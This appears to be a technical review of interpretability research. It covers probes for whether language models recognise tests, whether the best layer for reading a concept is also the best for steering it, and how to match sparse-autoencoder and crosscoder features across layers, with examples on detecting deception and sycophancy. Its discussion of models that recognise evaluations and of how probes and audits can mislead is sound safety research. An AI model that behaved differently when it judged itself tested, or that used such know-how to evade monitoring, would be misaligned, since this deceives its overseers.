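Qwen 2.5 14B has 48 layers, so a relative depth of 0.021 is layer 1. Manek numbers layers from 1 and takes activations before each layer's attention step. By those definitions, the 14B model's probe works best on vectors that no layer has yet changed. Each vector is just the token's embedding, which is the same wherever the token appears.

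The probe's direction would then have nothing to do with testing. The two versions of each question differ only in the answer letter, and activations at that letter contain only the embedding of A or of B. Suppose A is the answer that fits a test in *k* of the 203 questions. The difference between the two averages is

(2*k* − 203)/203 × (*e*<sub>A</sub> − *e*<sub>B</sub>)

where *e*<sub>A</sub> and *e*<sub>B</sub> are the embeddings of the two letters. Nguyen and colleagues balanced the letters to prevent this kind of bias, but 203 is odd, so the difference cannot be exactly zero. With *k* = 102 it is 1/203 of the gap between the letters. The recipe then rescales every direction to length 1, which turns this small remainder into a full-sized probe. Its sign depends on which letter has the extra question.

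A prompt of *n* tokens would get the score

*s* = (*v* · *e*₁ + *v* · *e*₂ + … + *v* · *e*<sub>*n*</sub>)/*n*

where *v* is the rescaled direction and *e*₁ to *e*<sub>*n*</sub> are the embeddings of the prompt's tokens. Every word has a fixed score, which measures how much more its embedding resembles that of one letter than the other, and the prompt's score is the average. Word order makes no difference. "The user is testing the model" and "the model is testing the user" would score the same, apart from any effect of capital letters on the tokens.

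Such a probe can still reach an AUROC of 0.754 if the two groups of prompts use different words and symbols. Benchmark questions tend to contain more digits, capital letters and lettered options than casual requests do. Nayan and colleagues compared the probe direction in Gemma 3 1B with the features of a sparse autoencoder, and the features they decoded on the evaluation side represented digits and capital letters. That was a small pilot on another model, and no single feature matched the direction closely, but the result is consistent with the recipe partly detecting formatting. Word embeddings alone can be enough for some classification tasks, as Leung's sentiment probe showed by scoring perfectly at the input.

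The 14B peak may not be at the embeddings, because Manek's code may number layers from 0. The code uses TransformerLens, a library for inspecting activations. The library's documentation, *TransformerBridge Model Structure*, identifies the activation Manek used as the residual stream entering a layer. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues features, labels the stream entering GPT-2 small's first layer as layer 0.

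The results also suggest that the layers are numbered from 0. Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 2 9B peak at layers 27 of 28, 35 of 36 and 41 of 42. With numbering from 0, these are all the last layer, where scores that keep rising to the end would peak, while numbering from 1 would put all three peaks at the second-to-last layer, which would be an odd coincidence. The exact match with Nayan and colleagues on the Llama models also suggests numbering from 0, since their table appears to count that way.

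If the code counts from 0, the best vectors in the 14B model have passed through one layer, and those in the 32B model through two. The scores would then no longer be pure word counts, since one round of attention could have brought in earlier words. The embeddings must also have scored below 0.754. But one layer is probably too little for the probe to capture the meaning of the answers. Determining whether "A" means "Yes" in a given question normally takes two rounds of attention, one to link each option's text to its letter and another to look up that text from the answer. After one layer, the direction probably still consists mostly of the difference between two letters.

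Manek cautiously suggests a different explanation for the shift, in which small models detect tests from local cues that become linearly separable only after much processing, while larger models encode the distinction more abstractly, as a property of the whole prompt that is available early. The later peaks could fit that explanation, but the earliest ones are hard to reconcile with it. A vector that has passed through no layers contains nothing about the rest of the prompt, and a single layer provides little of the processing needed to form an abstraction. A better explanation for the early peaks is that surface cues happen to line up with the letter direction in the larger models' embeddings.

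Manek recommends that designers of safety tests pay close attention to the surface properties of prompts, because making a task more complex may not hide that it is a test. This advice still holds under the new interpretation, because if average word scores can separate test prompts from real requests, a model has an easy cue available even if it doesn't use it.

### Where a model recognizes a test

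The layer where a probe peaks may not be the layer where the model recognizes a test. In a made-up example, a probe's AUROC rises from 0.50 to 0.75 at layer 5 and peaks at 0.76 at layer 30, so nearly all of the signal was readable 25 layers before the peak. The layer where accuracy first rises above what the embeddings give would be a better estimate of where the model computes something, provided that the test prompts do not differ from the other prompts in vocabulary or format.

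The direction in these studies comes from answers to yes-or-no questions, so its score on benchmark prompts measures how well it transfers. The layer where that score peaks need not be the one where the distinction is most linearly readable. In the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, the best such direction had an AUROC of 0.707, whereas a logistic regression probe that Nayan and colleagues fitted to the benchmark's own prompts reached 0.996. The probe may have relied partly on vocabulary, but the gap shows that a low score for the direction is poor evidence that a layer lacks the information.

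Models with early peaks do not consistently do better when asked directly, though one might expect them to if early peaks meant early recognition. In Qwen 2.5, the early-peaking 14B model reached an accuracy of 0.615, while the late-peaking 1.5B and 3B models did no better than chance despite having the family's highest AUROCs. The pattern is reversed in Gemma 2, where the late-peaking 2B model had the best accuracy of all 11 models, 0.770. Llama 3.2 1B had the highest AUROC and an accuracy of 0.508, although it gave a usable answer to only 60% of the prompts.

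Devbunova's prompts give better evidence of recognition because they vary format separately from context. Probes on the ten Gemma models still reached peak AUROCs between 0.631 and 0.752 on these prompts, so they seem to detect something besides format. However, the peaks occurred anywhere from layer 2 to the last layer, and each is the best of many scores. They support the claim that these models contain some information about test contexts, but they don't show the depth at which a model recognizes a test. Finding that depth would require changing the information at particular layers and measuring the effect on behaviour, as Nayan and colleagues began to do in separate steering experiments.

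## The layer that reads best and the layer that steers best

Researchers who want to steer a model also have to choose a layer, and many choose the one where a probe is most accurate. Several studies from 2026 tested this choice. The most accurate layer was often a poor place to steer, though how poor depended on the model, the concept and how the researchers measured behaviour. This matters for inspection too, because researchers steer to check whether a model uses what a probe detects, or to bring out a hidden quirk. If they steer at the wrong layer, the check can fail even though the model uses the concept.

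### Causal effect at a layer

Let *v* be a direction for some concept and *B* a measure of behaviour, such as the share of false answers. The causal effect of the direction at layer *l* is

*E*(*l*) = *B*(*h*(*l*) + *αv*) − *B*(*h*(*l*))

that is, the behaviour with steering at layer *l* minus the behaviour without it. To compare layers fairly, the pushes must be of similar size. Activations usually grow longer with depth, so the same *αv* is a large disturbance early on and a small one later. Researchers therefore scale the push to the length of the activations at each layer, or to the distance between the averages of the two classes. They also try a random vector of the same length, because any large enough disturbance will change what a model does.

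A made-up model with ten layers shows how a concept can be readable where steering it does nothing. Layer 2 writes a number *x* into the stream, 1 if the prompt looks like a test and 0 otherwise. Layer 4 works out a more careful value *c* from the whole prompt and adds *c* − *x*, which replaces the first estimate. Layer 7 uses the number to decide how cautious the answer should be, and no layer changes it after that. If the first estimate is always right, a probe scores perfectly at all nine layers from 2 to 10. A push *α* after layer 2 or 3 vanishes, because

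(*x* + *α*) + (*c* − (*x* + *α*)) = *c*

Steering the number after layer 4, 5 or 6 changes the decision. Steering after layer 7 still changes the number but not the decision, because layer 7 has already computed it. Steering therefore works at only three of the nine layers where the probe succeeds. If layer 7 computed the decision from something else, the number would be a by-product, and steering it would not change the decision at any layer.

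The last layer is a special case because only the conversion to word probabilities comes after it. Steering there mostly raises the scores of some words and lowers those of others, by about the same amounts whatever the prompt, and no later layer can use the change in further computation.

Earlier research on how language models store facts found the same mismatch. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) compared the layers where a causal test located a fact with the layers where editing the weights best changed that fact. The location barely predicted where an edit would succeed.

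### Emotion steering in three multimodal models

In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested the shortcut in three models that accept text, audio and images. They studied emotion, which all three kinds of input can convey and which a separate classifier can score in the model's output. Their results do not concern deception or any other safety behaviour.

For the reading curve, the team fitted linear probes at every layer to recognize five emotions in audio or images, then tested them on text. For the steering curve, they added an emotion direction at one layer at a time while the model responded to neutral prompts. They decided in advance to count reading and steering as separate if the correlation between the curves across layers was below 0.30 or the peaks were at least five layers apart.

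| Model | Depth of probe peak | Depth of steering peak | Layers between peaks | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 1.00 | 0.74 | 7 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 0.81 | 0.48 | 10 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 9 | 0.36 |

All three models met the distance criterion and none met the correlation criterion. The correlations were positive, so layers with more accurate probes tended to be better for steering too. The distance criterion is easy to meet by chance. Two layers drawn at random from 28 are at least five apart 70% of the time, and randomly chosen peaks would meet it in all three models about 40% of the time.

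The steering effect lost by using the wrong layer is more informative than the distance between the layer that reads best and the layer that steers best. In Qwen2.5-Omni, a push towards joy at the last layer, where the probe did best, raised the classifier's probability of joy by 0.02, the same as a random vector. A push at layer 18 raised it by 0.15, and pushes at layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 together raised it by 0.55. The paper's headline 26-fold gap compares the four-layer push with the last-layer push. The gap between layer 18 alone and the last layer is about sevenfold, and this ratio is rough because there were only 30 prompts and the 95% interval for layer 18 just includes zero. A larger sweep, with 100 responses per setting, found an increase of 0.19 at layer 18 and almost none at the last three layers, so steering probably does fail at the end of the network.

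However, the seven-layer distance in this model makes the conflict look larger than it is. The probe had reached 95% of its best accuracy by layer 20, where steering peaked on average across emotions. A researcher who picked the earliest layer with near-best accuracy, instead of the most accurate layer, would have picked a good layer for steering.

Wang and colleagues suggest that steering works best once the model has a stable representation of the emotion but has not yet chosen its words. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the logit lens first placed the emotion's name among the 50 likeliest tokens at layer 23, a little after the steering peak. They turned the idea into a formula:

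steering effect ∝ max(0, *p*(*l*) − *θ*) × max(0, *r*(*l*) − *τ*)

Here *p*(*l*) is the probe's accuracy at layer *l* and *r*(*l*) is the number of layers after it. They fitted the thresholds *θ* and *τ* separately for each model. The predicted peak was exactly right for Qwen2.5-Omni, one layer off for Phi-4 and nine layers off for MiniCPM. Since it is easy to match the position of one peak by adjusting two thresholds, the two successes are only weak evidence for the formula, and the failure is stronger evidence against it.

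MiniCPM's steering peak is also doubtful, and may just be the highest point of a noisy curve. When the team steered four of its layers towards joy at once, the probability of joy rose by only 0.02, with an interval that includes zero. Without MiniCPM, only two models, with peaks at 0.48 and 0.74, support the recommendation to steer between about half and three quarters of the way through.

### Two diffusion models with opposite results

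Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, compared two diffusion language models, MDLM and SEDD, and found a gap between the best layer for reading and the best layer for steering in only one of them. Diffusion language models start from masked text and refine all positions together over many steps. Both models have 124 million parameters and 12 layers, but different training objectives. MDLM's "absorbing" loss trains it to restore masked tokens, while SEDD's "score-entropy" loss trains it to estimate how much likelier one token is than another.

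The team steered sparse autoencoder features for sentiment at three consecutive layers at a time and measured how much the share of positive texts changed between the strongest pushes in opposite directions. In MDLM, the share changed by 74 percentage points at layers 5 to 7 and by only 60 at layers 9 to 11, although the sentiment probe peaked at layer 8. In SEDD, it changed by 39 points at layers 5 to 7 and by 91 at layers 8 to 10, close to the probe's peak at layer 11.

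For MDLM, Zhou and colleagues propose that steering at an earlier layer has more effect because the change passes through more layers, which can amplify it. SEDD has just as many layers, so this can't be a general rule, and they conclude that the training objective decides whether the gap between the best reading and steering layers appears. The evidence for that is thin. MDLM's probe accuracy stays between 82.7% and 84.7% from layer 5 onwards, so its best reading layer is only slightly better than the others in that range. LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model that also uses an absorbing loss, should behave like MDLM, but steering it worked best at layer 26 of 32, where the sentiment probe was within 0.1 points of its peak. The researchers see a mild gap in LLaDA because its strongest individual features are at layer 14, but there is no gap when measured by probe accuracy.

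The comparison shows that two models with the same architecture can need different steering layers. Steering SEDD at MDLM's best layers would lose more than half of the effect.

### Predicting the steering layer from the output step

A probe can use any direction that separates two classes. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes a stricter test, which asks whether the model's own output step could already extract the answer from an intermediate layer. The method, called the Linear Accessibility Profile, has five steps:

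1. Collect prompts with a known one-token answer, such as "Paris is the capital of".
2. At every layer, apply the logit lens and record the share of prompts for which the correct token comes out on top. This share is the linear accuracy.
3. At every layer, train a small neural network to adjust the activation before the same output step, and record the accuracy again. The improvement estimates how much of the answer is present in a form that the output step cannot use yet.
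4. Add small random vectors and measure how strongly the remaining layers amplify them. High amplification is a warning that steering may be unpredictable.
5. Steer at the layer with the highest linear accuracy. If it never exceeds 0.05, do not expect simple steering to work.

Billa tested the method on Gemma-2-2B with five kinds of prompt, including arithmetic, capitals and sequences such as days of the week. The steering vector was the average activation for one answer minus the average for the others, and its effect was measured as the rise in that answer's probability. Across the model's 26 layers, the rank correlation between linear accuracy and steering effect was between 0.72 and 0.87 for each kind of prompt. Both quantities grow with depth, and the pooled correlation was 0.51 after controlling for depth.

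The profile also helps predict which concepts respond to steering at all. For 24 two-way contrasts, such as Europe versus Asia, the correlation between peak linear accuracy and the strongest steering effect was between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models. Part of this correlation comes from concepts with both values near zero. Among concepts with a peak accuracy above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in two of the models and at least 0.84 in the other three.

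An ordinary logistic regression probe was little help in choosing which layer to steer. It scored above 93% at every layer, including the first, for all five kinds of prompt. For sequences, steering at the layer where the probe scored highest raised the target's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering.

In the clearest demonstration, Billa took prompts whose answer is London and added a vector pointing towards Paris. Adding it at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, where linear accuracy peaked at 0.20, made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". Adding it at the middle layer, 13, where linear accuracy was zero, did not change the text. In OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, which has 16 layers, steering likewise changed the text at layer 13 but not at layer 8.

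These results are strong evidence against always steering at the middle layer, but always steering at the second-to-last layer is simpler than using the profile and works almost as well. In Gemma-2-2B, it gave at least 99% of the best possible effect for three of the five kinds of prompt, 92% for arithmetic and 79% for geography. Using the profile also requires an exception for the last layer, where linear accuracy peaked for geography but steering gave only 0.1% of the best possible effect.

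Late layers also have an advantage built into the experiment, because the score and the outcome concern the same token. A vector added shortly before the output can raise the score of "Paris" without changing anything the model has computed about Big Ben. Joyful prose has no single target word, which may be why late steering failed for Wang and colleagues. Refusal is also more than one word, but in Billa's separate test on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the refusal direction separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly at the middle layer, and steering was effective from that layer onwards. Across the eight layers tested, separation and steering effect had a correlation of 0.945. Choosing a layer by how well it reads would therefore have worked for refusal in this small model.

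### Different layers for different inputs

All of these comparisons are meant to find one best layer per concept. In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) asked whether the best layer also changes from prompt to prompt. They used 13 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's personality and attitudes to AI risk. For each question, they added the steering vector at seven strengths and fitted a line to the model's preference for the target answer. A steep positive slope means steering works well on that question, and a negative slope means it backfires.

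In Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers, the best layer for a question was on average 3.8 layers from the best single layer overall. In Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, which has 40, the average distance was 6.5 layers. Choosing the best layer for every question raised the slope by 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen. These gains depend on hindsight, because finding the best layer requires trying every layer on the question itself, and a choice made this way can never do worse than a fixed layer.

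The team then trained a small network to predict the best layer from the text of the prompt. With the same steering vectors, this raised the average slope from 1.26 to 1.50 in the Llama model (19%) and from 1.49 to 1.68 in the Qwen model (12%). The comparison was with the best single layer for each set of questions, so the improvement is evidence that some of the variation between prompts is real and predictable. But the gain is much smaller than that from choosing each prompt's best layer in hindsight, and training the predictor requires a full sweep of the layers on every training question.

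The average at a fixed layer can also hide effects in opposite directions. In the Llama model, steering at the fixed layer moved about a quarter of the questions the wrong way or not at all. On a separate set of safety questions with free-form answers, the average slope was −0.05 at the fixed layer, indistinguishable from zero, and 0.86 when the layer varied with the prompt.

### Steering several layers for safety behaviours

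In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) chose separate layers for reading and steering three behaviours in the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They read at the earliest layer with the highest AUROC on training data. They steered at a block of five neighbouring layers because the effect was spread across several layers.

| Behaviour | Reading layer | Steering block |
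|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 11–15 |
| Awareness of high stakes | 20 | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 6–10 |

They chose the block with a measure called the normalised indirect effect. The model reads a transcript without the behaviour, then a question such as whether the assistant was being deceptive. Let *D* be the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no". The measure is

NIE = (*D*<sub>steered</sub> − *D*<sub>without</sub>) / (*D*<sub>with</sub> − *D*<sub>without</sub>)

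where "with" and "without" refer to average transcripts that do and do not show the behaviour, and "steered" refers to transcripts without it, read while the researchers add the vector. If *D* is −0.6 for honest transcripts, 0.6 for deceptive ones and 0 for steered honest ones, the effect is 0.5. The push has moved the model's verdict halfway.

The steering measure probably favours early layers. The researchers steer only the transcript's tokens, but the model answers at the end of a later question, so attention has to carry the altered information forward. Steering at a layer after attention has collected that information cannot change the answer. A probe isn't limited in this way because it reads the transcript's tokens directly. This may explain some of the gap between the layer that reads best, 20, and the layers that steer best, 6 to 10.

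The verdict can also change without a matching change in behaviour. Bajwa and Poesio had a second language model rate the steered model's text on a scale from 1 to 10. On conversations unlike the training data, the strongest steering for high stakes gave a normalised indirect effect of 1.34, but the rating only rose from 1.7 to 2.4. In one setting for sycophancy, the two measures moved in opposite directions, with the verdict shifting away from sycophancy (−0.53) while the rating rose from about 1 to 9.7. That high rating is hard to interpret because the text had become much less coherent, scoring 2.9 out of 10.

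How researchers compute the direction also matters. At twice the standard strength, in the same block of layers, a difference of averages moved the verdict on deception by 1.53, while a logistic regression direction moved it by only 0.13. Yet logistic regression was the better detector on new data. One possible reason is that good probe weights cancel noise. Suppose an activation has two numbers, where the first is the concept plus some noise and the second is the same noise alone. The weights (1, −1) recover the concept exactly, but a change in the concept moves the activation along (1, 0). Adding (1, −1) also lowers the second number, which a change in the concept alone never does.

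Nayan and colleagues added the evaluation-awareness direction at layers 4, 9 and 15 of the same Llama model while it judged whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. The model's AUROC on that task fell from 0.676 to 0.552, while random vectors changed it by 0.009. The same steering also changed the model's compliance with 200 harmful requests by up to 7.5 percentage points. Steering towards "evaluation" increased compliance, and steering towards "deployment" reduced it.

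Steering at one layer changed the AUROC by at most 0.017, but the team tested this on three other models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of layers. The starting value is also uncertain, because the paper elsewhere reports 0.644 for the unsteered Llama model, which would make the drop about 0.09. Still, the results with random vectors show that the direction matters, and the three layers did not include layer 12, where the probe had done best in this model.

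Steering at more layers does not always help. Wang and colleagues tried twelve pairs of layers for sadness, and six had a weaker effect than the best single layer. Gadgil and colleagues found that steering at two predicted layers worked best on multiple-choice questions when every prompt received the same vector, but one layer worked better when the vector was tailored to the prompt.

### What a failed attempt at steering can establish

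Suppose a probe detects deception at layer 20, a researcher adds the probe's direction there, and the answers do not change. The researcher can only conclude that the model does not use the concept if the same push would have changed the answers in a model that did use it. The experiments above give several reasons to doubt this. A push changed the model's response to the London prompts at layer 22 but not at layer 13. The direction found by logistic regression barely changed the verdict on deception at layers where another direction changed it strongly. For high stakes, the verdict changed while the model's writing hardly did, so a researcher who looked only at the writing would have reported almost no effect. And if a model encodes deception along dozens of directions, as the probes of Boxo and colleagues suggest, pushing on one may leave the rest to determine the answer.

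A negative steering result is stronger evidence when the search is wider. At a minimum, the search should cover every layer, with a direction computed for each, and several steering strengths. It also helps to run a positive control, in which the researcher uses the same method at the same layers to steer a concept the model is known to use, to show that the method can work there. Researchers should also examine inputs individually, because opposite effects on different inputs can average to zero.

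Deleting a direction instead of adding to it also helps, because deletion tests whether the model relies on what is already there. If deletion changes nothing, that shows only that the model does not rely on the deleted directions. In the date experiment in *When and How Long?*, the model did not need the probe's directions but did need others at the same layer.

Successful steering shows that later layers respond to a vector, but not that the model normally produces that vector or relies on it. Adding a "Paris" vector just before the output would change the model's answer about where Big Ben is, even if the model never used that direction to work out the location. Successful steering is better evidence of normal use if the steered activations stay within their ordinary range, the text remains coherent, and removing the same direction weakens the behaviour.

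## When features at two layers count as the same

Suppose an auditor finds a feature at layer 12 that is active when a model deceives users, and a similar one at layer 20. If they are the same feature, the auditor can combine the evidence, for example by detecting deception at layer 20 and steering at layer 12. If they are different, a steering result at layer 12 is little evidence about the feature at layer 20. "Same" can mean that the features have the same direction, that the same inputs activate them, or that they have the same effect on behaviour, and two features can meet one of these criteria but not another.

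### Three tests of sameness

The direction test uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites:

cos(*d*, *d*′) = (*d* · *d*′) / (|*d*| |*d*′|)

Two features can be far more similar than chance and still not be very similar. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares features in the first two layers of a model. Similarity was 10.7 standard deviations above that of random pairs for single-token features, and 4.0 above for features with several meanings. But random directions in a large space are almost perpendicular. In the 3,584 dimensions of Gemma-2-9B, four standard deviations would be a cosine of only about 0.07.

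The input test records the tokens on which each feature is active and measures the overlap. The effect test changes each feature and compares the resulting changes in the model's behavior. A narrower version deletes the feature at the earlier layer and checks whether the one at the later layer becomes inactive.

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, found that a feature can have the same direction at two layers but be active on different inputs. For each of several small Pythia models, they trained one sparse autoencoder on the activations of every layer, treating each layer's vector as a separate example, so each feature has a single direction for the whole network. For any given token, most features were active at only one layer, but that layer varied from token to token. The team had expected a feature to switch on at a token and stay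 on in later layers.

They measured how widely a feature's activity spreads across layers by the variance of the layer number at which it is active. For example, a feature active only at layer 4 on one token and only at layer 10 on another has a variance of 9 over the two tokens, but zero on each token alone. On average, a feature's variance over all tokens was 54 to 88% of the variance for all features together. Its variance on a single token was about 1 to 10% of its variance over all tokens. So a feature active at layers 4 and 10 has the same direction at both, but is mostly active at them on different tokens.

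Part of this pattern may come from the method. The autoencoder keeps only the 32 strongest features for each vector, so if a concept's direction changes slightly between layers, a neighbouring dictionary entry can replace the original one. Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for such changes with the tuned lens, but the pattern stayed broadly the same.

In the earlier ten-layer example, one number determines how cautious the answer is. It passes the direction and input tests from layer 4 to layer 10, but fails the effect test because changing it after layer 7 does nothing.

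### A direction that turns with depth

A concept can also stay in the stream while its direction changes. Suppose the direction for deception turns by 10 degrees per layer in a fixed plane:

*d*(*l*) = cos(10° × *l*) *u* + sin(10° × *l*) *v*

where *u* and *v* are perpendicular directions of length 1. The cosine similarity between two layers *n* apart is cos(10° × *n*). Suppose also that lies and truths differ by 3 units along *d*(*l*) at every layer, with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A probe fitted at one layer and moved to a deeper one without refitting then performs as follows.

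| Layers moved | Cosine similarity | AUROC of the moved probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.983 |
| 1 | 0.985 | 0.982 |
| 4 | 0.766 | 0.948 |
| 8 | 0.174 | 0.644 |
| 9 | 0.000 | 0.500 |
| 12 | −0.500 | 0.144 |
| 18 | −1.000 | 0.017 |

The probe can no longer detect the concept when it is applied nine layers after the one it was trained on, although the concept is still present and a new probe trained at any layer would have an AUROC of 0.983. The auditor's layers, 12 and 20, are eight apart, so comparing directions would suggest two nearly unrelated features. When the original probe is moved more than nine layers, it ranks lies below truths. Jayabahu's reversal has a different cause, because that experiment used a new probe at every layer.

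Matching the direction at each layer to the one at the next would connect layers 12 and 20, because every step has a similarity of 0.985. But 18 such steps can connect a direction to its exact opposite, so a chain of close matches doesn't guarantee that the first and last directions are similar. The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens handle drift with a separate translation for each layer.

### Matching features between separate dictionaries

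A single-layer dictionary needs an entry for every common concept in the residual stream at its layer, including concepts that earlier layers computed. If a concept persists for ten layers, ten autoencoders each have to learn it. The ten entries have unrelated positions in their dictionaries, and nothing links them.

In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) illustrate the duplication with five successive layers. Two features are present in all five, and the model combines them into a third that is present in the last three. Separate dictionaries for each layer would contain a total of 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 features for three concepts. Real collections are much larger. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) released 256 dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B, covering four sites in each of its 32 layers. Each site has two dictionaries,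 one with about 32,000 features and one with about 128,000.

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, tried to match features across layers of Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, using dictionaries of about 16,000 features. They first rescaled each feature's weights by its activation threshold, because activations grow with depth. They then paired the features of two layers one-to-one so that the paired weights were as similar as possible. GPT-4o mini compared Neuronpedia's written descriptions of the paired features and labelled each pair "same", "maybe" or "different". Each experiment used about 1,600 of these judgements, on 100 feature paths across 16 layers.

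Almost no pairs in the early layers counted as "same", but more did after layer 10. For features starting at layer 10, 12 or 20, similarity declined gradually and remained appreciable for about five layers. The auditor's gap of eight layers is longer than that.

Balagansky and colleagues attribute the poor matches in early layers mainly to the dictionaries, which varied widely in how many features were active at once. The average was 141 at layer 2, 59 at layer 3 and 125 at layer 4. However, it stayed between 68 and 83 from layer 5 to layer 24, so this variation does not easily explain the poor matches at layers 5 to 9. They also suggest that early features may have several meanings, which a short description can't capture. The pairing also forces every feature to have a partner, even if the other layer contains nothing like it.

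Matching distant layers directly worked better than chaining the matches between neighbours. Errors accumulate in a chain. If 90% of matches were right at each step, only 43% of features would still be matched correctly after eight steps. The success of direct matching suggests that many directions in the later layers of this model rotate by much less than 10 degrees per layer.

In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) matched each feature to the one with the most similar direction in the previous layer. This similarity was a good guide to whether both features were active on the same token. They also deleted the earlier feature to see whether the later one became inactive. It did so much more often when they deleted the closest match than when they deleted a random choice from the five closest.

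The deletion test overlaps with the direction test, because each layer adds to the stream and passes on what was already there. Deleting a direction at layer 11 weakens any feature with nearly the same direction at layer 12, unless layer 12 computes the feature again. This weakening is good evidence that the later feature depends on what the earlier layer passed on, but it doesn't establish that the two features have the same effect on behaviour.

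Cao, Do and Thai (2026) argue in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* that matching features by direction works only between similar layers. They instead represent each feature by the tokens on which it is most active, weighted by how strongly it activates on each. To compare a feature at layer 12 with one at layer 20, they take the top tokens for both features and look up all those tokens' activations at one of the two layers. They then calculate how far one weighted set of activations would have to move to become the other (the Wasserstein distance). Rotation between the layers doesn't matter, since all the activations come from the same layer. They report better matches than direction-based methods, for both neighbouring and distant layers. But because the method is based on inputs, it can't separate features that are active in the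 same contexts and do different things, such as one that recognizes a lie and one that helps the model tell it.

Any match rate between layers needs a baseline, because two dictionaries for the same layer also differ. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares dictionaries of equal size that differ in how many features can be active at once. When a match required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, 76% of features matched between dictionaries of 512 features, but only 50% matched between dictionaries of 32,768. According to Barez and colleagues, often fewer than half of the features stay the same when researchers retrain a dictionary with a different random seed. A match rate of 50% between layers could therefore occur even if the model's own features were the same at both layers.

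Much lower match rates are also hard to interpret if features are matched by direction alone. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) found that only 2 to 3% of features in models trained on single-cell data matched one in the next layer, and concluded that the models rebuild their biological content at every layer. The rate would also be low if the same features persisted but their directions changed rapidly between layers. Only comparing the inputs that activate the features could distinguish these two explanations.

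### Crosscoders

A crosscoder learns one dictionary for several layers at once, so nobody has to match features afterwards. For each token, it calculates a single strength for feature *i* from the activations of all the layers:

*f*<sub>*i*</sub> = max(0, Σ<sub>*l*</sub> *e*<sub>*i*</sub>(*l*) · *h*(*l*) + *b*<sub>*i*</sub>)

Here *h*(*l*) is the activation at layer *l*, *e*<sub>*i*</sub>(*l*) is the feature's list of encoder weights for that layer, and *b*<sub>*i*</sub> is a constant. The crosscoder then reconstructs each layer separately:

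*ĥ*(*l*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *f*<sub>*i*</sub> *d*<sub>*i*</sub>(*l*) + *c*(*l*)

The strength *f*<sub>*i*</sub> is the same at every layer, but the decoder vector *d*<sub>*i*</sub>(*l*) can differ in direction and length, and *c*(*l*) is another constant. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty with weight *λ*:

Σ<sub>*l*</sub> |*h*(*l*) − *ĥ*(*l*)|² + *λ* Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *f*<sub>*i*</sub> Σ<sub>*l*</sub> |*d*<sub>*i*</sub>(*l*)|

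A crosscoder therefore treats features at two layers as the same if they activate on the same inputs, even if their directions differ. In the rotation example, it could use one feature whose decoder vector turns by 10 degrees per layer.

The decoder norm |*d*<sub>*i*</sub>(*l*)| shows how much a feature contributes to the reconstruction at each layer. If a feature has a strength of 2 and norms of 1 at layer 12 and 0.5 at layer 20, it contributes vectors of length 2 and 1. A norm near zero means the crosscoder doesn't use the feature to reconstruct that layer.

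Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced crosscoders in October 2024 and presented their results as preliminary. They trained one crosscoder on all the layers of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate autoencoders. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a lower loss, which suggests that much of the structure repeats across layers. But it needed about twice as much computing power as the autoencoders to reach a given loss.

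Most features had their largest norm at one layer. For some, the norm fell suddenly on either side of that layer, but often it declined gradually, and many features had substantial norms at most or all layers. The features' directions were much more stable across layers than chance would predict, but they still changed considerably, even where the norm remained high.

Lindsey and colleagues left open two explanations for features that build up gradually. Several layers may compute parts of the feature in parallel, or one layer may produce it and a later one amplify it. Suppose a feature's contribution to the stream is 1 after layer 5 and 2 after layer 6. If each layer independently adds 1, deleting layer 5's contribution leaves 1. If layer 6 instead doubles what it receives, the same deletion leaves 0. The norms before deletion are the same in both cases, so only an intervention or an analysis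 of the layers' computations can distinguish them.

### Whether a crosscoder creates the unity it finds

Because a crosscoder gives each feature one strength for all layers, it may merge features that the model keeps separate. Suppose layer 5 has a feature for "the prompt mentions an exam", layer 20 has one for "someone is testing me", and 95% of the tokens that activate either one activate both. The crosscoder can use a single dictionary entry for the two. The sparsity penalty doesn't discourage this, since it adds up the norms the same way whether they belong to one feature or two. A limited dictionary makes merging more likely, because merging frees an entry for something else. However, merging worsens reconstruction on the remaining 5% of tokens, which may include the cases that an auditor most needs to tell apart.

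Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, give evidence that decoder norms overstate how widely a feature spreads. They trained crosscoders on eight middle layers of four language models and calculated two scores for each feature. Both have the form

coherence = (sum over layers) / (largest value at any one layer)

and run from 1, for a single layer, to 8, for equal values at all eight. One score uses the decoder norms. The other uses the relative change in the feature's strength when the researchers set one layer's input to zero. The average was above 7 for the norms but only about 2 for the inputs. A typical feature therefore helped to reconstruct all eight layers, but the crosscoder detected it from about two.

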